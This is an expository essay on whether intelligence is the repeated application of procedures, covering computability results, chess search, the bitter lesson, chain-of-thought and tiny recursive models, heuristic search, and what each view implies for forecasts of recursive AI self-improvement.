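# Whether intelligence is the repeated application of procedures, and what follows for recursive self-improvement

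## What the question asks

Some researchers in artificial intelligence hold that intelligence is nothing but procedures applied repeatedly. In their view, a person or machine that plays chess well, proves a theorem or plans a journey is carrying out many small, exact steps, none of which requires understanding. They place the intelligence in the steps and their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) gave a one-sentence rule for playing chess as an example in *A Formula for Intelligence*. Other writers agree that machines can be intelligent but emphasize knowing where to look for an answer or learning quickly from little experience. Still others deny that any procedure could be enough, because they think minds do things that no computation can.

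The disagreement affects forecasts of AI that improves itself. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out that this process can repeat, with one AI system creating a second and the second a third. The speed of such a series depends partly on what each system has to get better at. If intelligence comes from a short procedure and a lot of computing, forecasts of self-improvement depend mostly on forecasts of computing power. If it rests on a large stock of knowledge that somebody has to collect, each new system may have to wait for experiments and data. If no procedure is enough to produce intelligence, programs that rewrite programs will fall short of it however long they run.

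Forecasters disagree widely about recursive self-improvement. A reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, contrasts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects capability to rise quickly and abruptly once a system can improve itself, with the economist Robin Hanson, who expects improvements to accumulate slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning roughly how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. A theory of what intelligence is limits which guesses about those returns are reasonable, though it does not determine them.

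The word "intelligence" is part of the difficulty. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds no widely accepted definition and examines six candidates: performance on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adaptation to an environment, efficiency in learning, and the ability to predict. The choice matters because a table of the right answers to a given IQ test would be intelligent if intelligence were just a good score on that test, but not if it were efficiency in learning, since the table learns nothing. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that such definitions are more or less satisfactory for a purpose, not right or wrong, and it seems sensible to do the same here. The words "procedure" and "reduces to" can be defined more precisely.

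### Procedures, iteration and search

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine could carry out. Logicians have a stricter notion, the "effective method", which *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines by four conditions. The instructions must be exact and finite in number. Following them without error must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person with only paper and pencil must be able to carry them out, at least in principle. Carrying them out must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity".

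The standard example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the facts. The clerk writes each combination of true and false for the simple statements on its own row, works out whether the formula is true in that row, and answers yes if it is true in every row. The formula "it is raining or it is not raining" has two rows and is true in both.

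The claim about intelligence strikes many people as wrong because the steps of a procedure must require no insight, so the claim implies that insight is made up of steps that need none. This isn't contradictory, just as a liquid can be wet even though its molecules are not, but it could still be false.

Iteration means applying the same procedure again and again, each time to the result of the last application. In symbols,

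x(t+1) = f(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state after t steps and f is the procedure, which stays fixed. The factorial, the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), fits this form. The factorial of 4 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Let the state be a pair of numbers, a counter and a running product, and let f add one to the counter and then multiply the product by the new counter. Starting from (0, 1), the states are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) and (4, 24), and the answer is 24. The state changes at every step and f never does.

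Search means generating candidate solutions and testing them until one is good enough. For example, we can find the smallest divisor of 91 above 1 by testing 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 7, which passes. This is a kind of iteration, where f keeps the candidate if it divides 91 and otherwise adds one. Trying every number in turn is called brute force, because it doesn't use any knowledge about which candidates are likely to work. Knowing that an odd number has no even divisors halves the work, since only 3, 5 and 7 need testing.

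The search for a divisor of 91 has to end, because 91 divides itself. A program that looks for a whole number whose square is 2, however, will test 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Logicians call a search without an upper limit unbounded. Strictly, an unbounded search counts as an effective method only when some candidate is sure to pass the test.

### When the procedure itself changes

In a system that improves itself, the thing that changes from step to step is the procedure:

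f(t+1) = F(f(t)).

Here f(t) is the current version of the system, and F, the improvement operator, is whatever turns one version into the next, including the test for which version is better. Suppose f is the divisor program and F makes a small random change to it, checks that the answers are still right, and keeps the change if the program runs faster. After a while f may skip the even numbers, but F is no better at improving programs than it was at the start.

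Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which a system's improvements also raise its ability to make further improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes RSI from self-modification and ordinary self-improvement. Self-modification changes only how a program looks, as when a virus disguises its code. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program for its task and soon meets diminishing returns. A small example of RSI would be a program that looks for better search rules and then uses the rules it finds to search for more. If the first rule took eight days to find, the next might take four, and the one after that two.

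Applying a system to itself does not guarantee this pattern. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, working on its own code. In his illustration, the first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The gains stop because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slower one, only in less time. The LessWrong page concludes that once a system can improve its own ability to improve, each step will bring exponentially more improvement. That does not follow, because the size of each step depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

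If F stays fixed, self-improvement is also iteration. The equation f(t+1) = F(f(t)) has the same form as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), but F is applied to a program instead of a number. F can take a program as input because a program is also data. Alan Turing showed this in 1936 with his universal machine, which can imitate any other machine by reading a description of it from its tape.

The description also covers a system that rewrites all of itself, including the part that does the improving. Suppose each version of the program takes its own text as input and writes its successor. Then F is the rule "run the current program on its own text", and that rule stays the same even if no line of the original program survives. If data or corrections come in from outside, the equation needs another term and becomes f(t+1) = F(f(t), d(t)), where d(t) is whatever arrives at step t, but F can still stay fixed.

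So "self-improvement is only iteration" is true but not very informative, because it describes both the compiler that stalls and the searcher that speeds up. They differ in the content of F. Another question about the content of F, which Yampolskiy leaves open, is whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay the same from one generation to the next.

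The American logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 applies to every such F. For any computable rule that turns each program into a program, there is at least one program whose old and new versions give the same outputs for the same inputs. No computable improvement operator can therefore change what every program does. This is a mild limit on RSI, because that program may be a useless one that never produces an answer, a self-improving system may never arrive at it, and the new version may still be faster than the old.

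### Three readings of "reduces to"

Carnap noticed, as Chen recounts, that scholars who quarrelled over the definition of probability often had different concepts in mind, some meaning a degree of confirmation and others a long-run frequency. Something similar happens when people argue over whether intelligence reduces to repeated procedures. They may mean any of these:

- **Computability:** some program could do everything that intelligence does.
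- **Compactness:** a short program could do it, given enough computing power.
- **Brute force:** trying possibilities blindly could do it with resources that somebody could actually have.

A task can satisfy the compactness reading but fail the brute-force one because the computing power it needs exists only in theory. The truth-table test takes a few lines to state, but the number of rows doubles with each new simple statement. Ten statements need 1,024 rows. A hundred need about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a machine checking a billion rows a second about 40 trillion years.

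A task can also be computable without having a short program. A program can print a telephone directory, but if the numbers follow no pattern, the program has to contain them all and is about as long as the directory. The length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Intelligence could be like the directory, an enormous collection of particular facts and skills with little in common, in which case a program for it would exist but would be far too long to write on a page.

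Brute force also requires a way to test each candidate, so it is simple to describe only when the test is simple. Dividing 91 by 7 shows whether 7 is a factor, but no comparably short test shows whether a new scientific theory is good, or whether version 12 of an AI system is more intelligent than version 11. Anyone who claims that intelligence is brute force therefore has to explain how candidates are tested as well as how they are generated.

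The same distinctions apply to self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes a method that considers every possible string of program code up to some length and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. In theory, the method finds a better program if one exists. It is also compact, since it can be described in one sentence. But there are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, and 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, so Yampolskiy calls the method infeasible in practice. Self-improvement by this method therefore reduces to a simple procedure on the compactness reading but not on the brute-force reading.

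### Kleene's normal form theorem

There is a famous result that looks like a proof that all thinking is search. In 1936 Kleene showed that every computable function can take the form

f(x) = U(μs T(e, x, s)).

The number e encodes the program for f, and x is the input. The number s encodes a candidate record of a complete computation. T is a mechanical test of whether s correctly records program e running on input x, step by step, until it finishes. The symbol μs means "the smallest s that passes", and U reads the answer off the end of the record. *The Normal Form Theorem*, from the Open Logic Project's textbook, describes this as going through all the numbers until one of them encodes a finished computation, then extracting the result. One unbounded search is enough for any computable function, and the test always finishes because it only checks a finite record against fixed rules.

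A simplified case shows how this works. Take the factorial of 3. The running products are 1, 1, 2 and 6, and a single number can encode that list if the entries become the powers of successive primes: 2^1 × 3^1 × 5^2 × 7^6 = 17,647,350. Now count upwards from 1. Factorise each number and check whether the powers of its primes start with 1 and then grow by multiplication with 1, 2 and 3. Every number fails until 17,647,350. The last power in it is 6, which is the answer. (Kleene's own encoding records the computation in more detail and so gives far larger numbers.)

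The search replaces three multiplications with more than seventeen million trials and discovers nothing, because it looks for the transcript of a program we already had. Everything specific to the task is in e, while T and U are the same for a program that adds two numbers as for one that designs aircraft. If intelligence is computable, the computability reading follows immediately, and Kleene's theorem adds that a single search over a mechanical test is enough. But the same is true of addition, so this cannot be what makes anything intelligent. The theorem also does not favour the compactness reading, since it puts no limit on the size of e, or the brute-force reading, since the search needs so many trials even for the factorial of 3. People who agree that intelligence is computable can still disagree about how long the program has to be and how much blind trial is practical.

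Whether intelligence is computable is a separate dispute. The claim could be false, because some well-defined functions can't be computed by any program. Turing's example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a procedure H always answered it correctly. One could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program finishes when it runs on its own text. G runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When G runs on its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

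The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could obtain by an effective method. It concerns the rote work of human clerks, who were called "computers" in 1936. It leaves open whether everything a mind does is work of that kind, so it does not establish that intelligence is the repeated application of procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some of the claims about physics and the mind that now go by the same name are at best very distant relatives of what Church and Turing proposed.

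## Intelligence as a simple procedure repeated many times

Kurzweil asked in 1992 whether a short formula could explain intelligence, using chess as his test case. His rule is to choose the best move every time, assuming the opponent will do the same. The rule defines the best move by referring to the best move, but it works as a program because each use of the rule deals with a position one turn closer to the end of the game.

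### A chess program that calls itself

Kurzweil named the program Pick Best Move. It lists every legal move and sets up the board that would follow from each. It then runs itself on each of those boards from the opponent's side to work out the opponent's reply. Each of those runs starts further runs to work out the first player's response, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The results then pass back up to the position on the real board.

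Programmers call a procedure recursive when it uses itself in this way. A computer carries it out by keeping a list of unfinished runs and repeatedly applying the same steps to that list, so recursion is also iteration.

For example, suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and White has two moves after each reply. The program stops there and scores the eight final positions by counting pieces, where a higher score is better for White.

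| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can reach next | White's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 4 or 1 | 4 |
| B | B1 | 9 or 0 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 2 or −1 | 2 |

Black picks the reply that leaves White worst off, so White can't expect to get the 9. Black would answer A with A2, which leaves White with 4, and B with B2, which leaves White with 2. White therefore plays A.

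The whole calculation fits on one line:

V(p, d) = the largest value of −V(q, d − 1).

Here p is the current position, d is the number of turns left to look ahead, and q runs over the positions reachable in one move. When d is zero, V is the piece count from the perspective of the player to move. The minus sign turns one player's gain into the other's loss, so a single function can play both sides. Only the list of legal moves and the piece count are specific to chess. Kurzweil points out that a programmer who swaps in the rules of another game gets a player for that game.

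### What each extra turn costs

Kurzweil's full search would play perfect chess. The search has to end, because repeated moves count as a draw, so no line of play can go on forever. But he estimated that choosing the first move would take about 40 billion years, so perfect chess satisfies the compactness reading but not the brute-force one.

His remedy was to stop after a fixed number of turns and add up the pieces, with ten points for a queen and five for a rook. He put the price of looking one turn further, meaning one move by one player, at about eight times the computation. If a computer becomes k times faster, the number of extra turns it can see in the same time is

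log k / log 8.

For k = 10,000 this is about 4.4, or roughly two moves by each side. Doubling the speed buys a third of a turn.

Chess computers later gave some support to that estimate. In a New York Review of Books review of a later book by Kurzweil, the philosopher John Searle reports that IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and that its programmers could have it look twelve turns ahead. Twelve turns at a factor of eight make about 69 billion positions, which Deep Blue would examine in just under six minutes. That is slow for a tournament move but the right order of magnitude.

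Kurzweil's forecast was also accurate. He estimated that the best chess programs of 1992 were rated about 2600 and gaining 45 points a year, while the world champion was rated 2800. At that rate, the programs would close the gap in about four and a half years, by early 1997. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, that year.

Deep Blue's victory is the best evidence for this view. A formula that can be stated in a sentence reached the top level of chess, a game long associated with intelligence, roughly when the growth of computing power suggested it would. Kurzweil concluded that either the formula captures at least some forms of intelligence or chess requires none. But some of Deep Blue's strength came from chess knowledge that people had put in. According to Searle, its engineers claimed to use about 8,000 factors in scoring a position, including many besides the values of the pieces.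 The match alone doesn't show how much this knowledge contributed.

### Three levels of problem

Kurzweil did not think that lookahead was enough for everything. He sorted problems into three levels:

- **Level 1** problems are small enough to analyse completely. Noughts and crosses is an example.
- **Level 2** problems are too big for that, but limited lookahead with a crude score at the end matches most people or all of them. He put chess here.
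- **Level 3** problems defeat the crude score. A program would have to make a deep judgement about each position at which it stops. He put the board game Go here, along with parts of mathematics and many practical problems.

Faster computers move problems from level 2 to level 1, but they help much less with level 3. In Go, meaningful progress takes a very long sequence of moves, so looking a few more turns ahead helps little. Counting pieces also does not show who is ahead.

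For these judgements Kurzweil proposed a second formula, the neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training corrects a little at a time. For example, a network with a single weight w might have to learn to turn 2 into 6 by multiplying it by w, so the right value of w is 3. If w starts at 1 and each correction closes 40 per cent of the gap between w and 3, w goes to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.57, and continues to approach 3. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, but training them also consists of repeating one simple correction.

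Adding neural networks changes the claim. The rule for correcting weights is about as short as the rule for looking ahead, but the trained network can be enormous because it stores regularities learned from its examples. So the compactness reading applies to the recipe for acquiring the skill, which does not include the examples. Kurzweil also observed that human chess players rely mostly on learned patterns and do little lookahead. Building a machine that matches them by lookahead therefore does not explain how their intelligence works.

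### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more broadly, from the history of AI, that general methods that make use of computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which makes much more of it available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers usually work as if their computers will stay the same, in which case the way to improve performance would be to build in human knowledge. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

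Chess is his first example. When deep search beat Kasparov, most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, networks that learn from data similarly replaced programs built to look for edges and simple shapes.

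Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that programmers should stop trying to write them down and instead build the process that discovers them. He therefore accepts something like the compactness reading for how a mind learns, but not for what it knows.

One objection is that search and learning, like brute force, need a way to test candidates. Candidates were easy to test in Sutton's examples, because a game has a winner and a recording has a correct transcript. Where programmers have to make up a substitute test, more computation will only find candidates that do better on it. A defender of Sutton can reply that hand-built knowledge has the same problem, since rules about good novels contain somebody's guess about what makes a novel good. Where people can recognise quality without defining it, a network can at least learn from their judgements.

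The reply seems right as a defence of Sutton's comparison between general methods and built-in knowledge, but it does not show that computing power is sufficient. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks on what range of problems. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *ARC Prize 2025*. They write that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task if the training data cover it well enough and the results can be checked. They add that collecting the knowledge and building the checks is relatively expensive, specialised work.

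### What written steps add to a language model

Large language models are neural networks of a type called the transformer. A transformer computes the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Harder questions don't get more layers, so the model can do more work in sequence only by writing down intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. The model adds each token to the text and then applies the same network to the longer text, so it is iterating a procedure whose state is the text.

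The benefit is clearest in tasks where each step depends on the one before. If a ball starts under cup 1 of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 2, the ball moves to 3, then 4, then 2. Anyone who writes down the ball's position after each swap can follow a thousand swaps the same way as three. A transformer that has to answer without writing down these positions must process all thousand swaps in its fixed number of layers.

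Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much the written steps can add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. Leaving aside logarithmic factors on the right,

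TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The consequences depend on how many tokens the transformer may write.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth with majority-vote gates can handle |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only about log n of memory |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs a fixed, finite memory, such as following the cups, and possibly more |
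| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the polynomial-time problems |

A computer can solve a polynomial-time problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Examples include checking whether two points in a network are connected and solving systems of linear equations.

The left half of the result holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine one token at a time. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the past movements to find where the machine is on its tape, looks up the latest token that wrote there, and applies the machine's rule. The right half holds because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer. It has to process about n + t(n) tokens and look back over at most that many for each one, so the number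 of steps it needs grows at most as about the square of n + t(n).

The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers can gain digits in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. For the left half, it also assumes that attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens, gives equal weight to every token it selects and ignores the current one, and that the network uses a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. The claim that one pass is not enough to follow the cups depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe.

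This strongly supports the idea that repetition matters, since the network is the same in every row of the table and only the number of repeats changes. But what the steps achieve also depends on the weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the left half shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The polynomial-time problems also include sorting a list, so this theorem, like Kleene's, does not identify anything distinctive about intelligence.

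*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds experimental support. It tested transformers on four arithmetic problems and found that, for the three inherently serial ones, they could express the right function only when they wrote out steps.

The gains can be expensive in commercial systems. Chollet and colleagues report results on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. A program from the firm Poetiq that repeatedly revises a model's answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version of the test from 31 to 54 per cent, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Long reasoning is also sometimes unnecessary. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning on a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96.

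### A tiny network applied to its own answer

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), takes repetition much further. It is a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million weights, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions. It keeps the question x, its current answer y, and working notes z in memory. The network updates the notes six times using x, y and z, then updates the answer once using y and z. It repeats these seven updates three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps, so it can run up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times on one puzzle.

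Training compares the answer with the correct one after every improvement step, and each new step starts from the previous step's answer and notes. The network therefore learns to improve a flawed draft. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared TRM with a larger network that answers in one pass and with TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which uses two networks that update at different rates.

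| Test (% correct) | One pass, 27 million weights | HRM, 27 million | TRM, 5–7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0 | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Cutting the repeats within each step to two rounds of two note updates lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4 to 73.7 per cent. Increasing them to four rounds of eight updates also lowered it, to 84.2. The network had to suit the task as well. The version that scored 87.4 on Sudoku has no attention and solved none of the mazes. The other three TRM scores in the table come from a version with attention.

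Later work suggests that how much the repetition helps depends heavily on the puzzle, and on ARC-AGI-1 it seems to help little. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy of TRM, which scored 38.25 per cent after the first step and 40.5 at the end. Running the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote added 10.75 points. TRM also receives an identifier for each puzzle, and with a wrong or blank identifier it solved nothing. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier may retrieve a stored solution method. If so, much of the work on these puzzles happens in training, before the repetition begins.

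Repetition matters on hard Sudoku. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 puzzles for 512 steps instead of 16. The share solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent for the model with attention and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent for the one without, so most of the puzzles left unsolved at 16 steps only needed more steps. Extra steps do not help every repeating network, though. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found that a language model that reuses its layers gained nothing from repeating them more times than it had averaged in training.

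A repeated procedure can also get stuck on a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reports that giving TRM 100 times as many steps on a mixed set of pencil puzzles raised its score only from 62.6 to 69.4 per cent. The researchers then used the same amount of computation for 100 parallel runs, adding random noise to each, and chose among the results with a part of the network that estimates whether an answer is correct. That scored 89.8 per cent. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 92 of the 100 noisy runs went wrong in the same way and 8 reached the right answer. The large gain came from trying different paths and choosing well among the results, so the improved system relies on search as well as repetition.

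What the network learns to do with each repeat probably matters more than the exact form of the loop. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis of HRM in which training on successive drafts raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, while the repeated updates within each draft added only about three points. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also describes training on successive drafts as apparently a main driver of performance. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the notes into a single memory with one update rule. Their version scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on Sudoku-Extreme with the same data, number of weights and computation.

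### What the view implies for self-improvement

Searle describes Kurzweil's later position as the belief that intelligence consists of finding the right formulas and applying them over and over. If that is correct, progress in AI should follow computing power once people have the formulas. Kurzweil expected people to finish finding them within a few decades.

Even if intelligence is a simple procedure repeated many times, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow. In the chess example, each extra turn of lookahead takes eight times as much computing power, so exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in lookahead. A chess program that rewrote its own code to run twice as fast would see a third of a turn further, and seeing further would not help it with the next rewrite. Other abilities may improve more with added computing power, and a system that is good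 at programming or chip design could use its gains to improve itself further.

The view also implies that self-improvement needs no special insight. If discovery is search and learning, then so is discovering better AI methods, and the improvement operator can be as simple as the trial and error that sped up the divisor program. Sutton's advice that the search should be "by our methods, not by us" fits this view, although he was writing about building agents, not about machines that redesign themselves.

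The history of TRM can support either side. TRM's gains over HRM, and Glass and colleagues' gains over TRM, came from better designs rather than more computing power, which suggests that insight played a role. Yet Jolicoeur-Martineau admits to having no theory of why the repetition helps so much, and describes trying several other changes that failed. To that extent the research was trial and error, which a machine could in principle have done. But Jolicoeur-Martineau tried a few dozen changes at most, out of a vast number of possible ones, and several worked. A machine that tried changes at random would need far more computing power to do as well.

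## Intelligence as guided search

Kurzweil's chess program spends nearly all its time on moves that no competent player would consider. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that skipping such moves is a sign of intelligence. They agreed that minds solve problems by searching, but denied that more searching means more intelligence. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they wrote that intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

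Newell and Simon therefore rejected the brute-force reading of the claim that intelligence reduces to repeated procedures. Their view is only partly compatible with the compactness reading, because a short search program may need a great deal of knowledge to guide it.

### A problem as something to search

Newell and Simon described a problem as a starting state, a set of operators that change one state into another, and a goal. In chess, the states are positions, the operators are legal moves, and the goal is any position where the opponent is checkmated. In a mathematical proof, the starting state is a set of axioms, the operators are rules of inference, and the goal is the theorem.

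In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks how people can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Newell and Simon answered that stating a problem requires only a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. For example, chess players can recognise checkmate even though nobody has a way to generate only winning moves.

Newell and Simon (1976) proposed in their heuristic search hypothesis that physical symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols and carries out processes on them, and they counted both computers and human beings as examples. They offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of experiments, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and did not claim to have proved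 it.

Search needs guidance because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. If each state leads to B others, a search D steps deep has B^D paths. Ten steps with ten options each give 10^10 paths, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in under three hours. A heuristic that leaves two options at each step cuts the number to 1,024, which takes about a millisecond. At twenty steps, the same computer would need about three million years without the heuristic and about a second with it. The guided search still grows exponentially, so it also becomes impractical at greater depths.

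A heuristic can also discard the answer. If it keeps the right option 95 per cent of the time at each step, it keeps a ten-step solution only about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95^10 is roughly 0.6.

Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can be more intelligent than another at finding them, only luckier. For a heuristic to help, the problem has to contain some pattern, and the system has to detect it and change what it tries next. How well a search procedure works therefore depends partly on the problems it is applied to.

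Where the pattern is strong enough, the search has no wrong turns. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, a program could try numbers one after another. It could also use the fact that the solution must have x alone on the left, and remove whatever prevents that. Subtracting 2x gives 3x + 3 = 15, subtracting 3 gives 3x = 12, and dividing by 3 gives x = 4. Newell and Simon used an equation of this form to argue that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. They still called the second method a search, with only one branch at each step, because each expression is a candidate made by modifying the previous one.

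### The British Museum method

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw called unguided search for proofs in logic the "British Museum" method, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. The method lists everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reaches the wanted theorem. With unlimited time, it finds any proof that exists.

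The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, tried a small number of promising techniques instead of searching exhaustively. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) reports that they gave it the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that their best exhaustive method would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

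That estimate depends on the hardware. Their computer carried out about 15,000 operations a second, and a machine a million times faster would cut a thousand years to about nine hours. Faster computers could therefore have made the exhaustive method practical for these theorems, though not for proofs many steps longer. In exchange for its speed, the Logic Theorist failed to prove 14 theorems that the exhaustive method would in principle have reached.

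### How the General Problem Solver works

The Logic Theorist's heuristics applied only to logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the problem-solving methods from the subject matter, so that the same methods could work on logic, algebra or trigonometry. Newell, Shaw and Simon described GPS in a conference paper published in Computers and Automation (1959).

The main heuristic is means-ends analysis. The program compares the current object with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator doesn't fit the object, making it fit becomes a new goal. In the paper's everyday example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a new battery, so the parent now has the smaller problem of getting one.

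GPS has three types of goal:

- transform object a into object b
- apply operator q to object a
- reduce the difference d between a and b

Each type of goal leads to goals of the other types. To transform a into b, GPS finds a difference and sets the goal of reducing it. To reduce the difference, it picks a relevant operator and sets the goal of applying it. To apply the operator, it may first have to transform a into a suitable form, which is another goal of the first type. GPS uses the same loop for every subject. It evaluates each goal, drops it if it looks unpromising, and otherwise selects a method and runs it.

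One of the logic problems GPS solved was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using twelve permitted rules.

| Current expression | Most important difference | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | The two main parts are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The left part has "if" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "if A then B" as "not A or B" |
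| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

In the second row A stands for "not P", so "not A" is "not not P", which is P.

GPS also made a false start there, according to the web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*. It first considered a rule that turns an "or" into an "and", but the rule required an "or" in the left part, which GPS was already trying to produce. GPS rejected this new goal as no easier than the one it already had, and moved on to the rule that worked. The whole solution took 16 goals. If ten moves had been possible at each step, a blind search would have had up to 1,000 three-step paths to check.

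GPS owed much of this efficiency to its programmers, who gave it a table showing which rules affect which differences and a ranking of the differences by importance. According to the 1959 paper, a program could work out the table itself by comparing the two sides of each rule. But someone also had to express the problem as objects and operators, which is sometimes the hard part.

In a famous example from Newell and Simon, 32 dominoes exactly cover the 64 squares of a chessboard. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program that tries arrangements of dominoes has far too many to check. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works.

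Noticing the colours leaves almost no need for search. Newell and Simon suggested that the solver may still be searching, but among ways of representing the problem instead of among arrangements. They admitted that this idea was largely unexplored. It is hard to assess without a test for good representations, because the usefulness of counting colours is obvious only once the argument is complete.

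### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky has proposed a definition that doesn't depend on symbols or operators. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. To optimise is to bring about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, and in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he measured it in bits:

optimisation power = log₂(N / n).

Here N is the number of possible outcomes, and n is the number that are at least as good as the one achieved. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, the result is worth 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Random sampling would need about 1,024 tries on average to match it. Each further bit doubles the number of tries, so an 11-bit result takes about 2,048 and a 20-bit result about a million.

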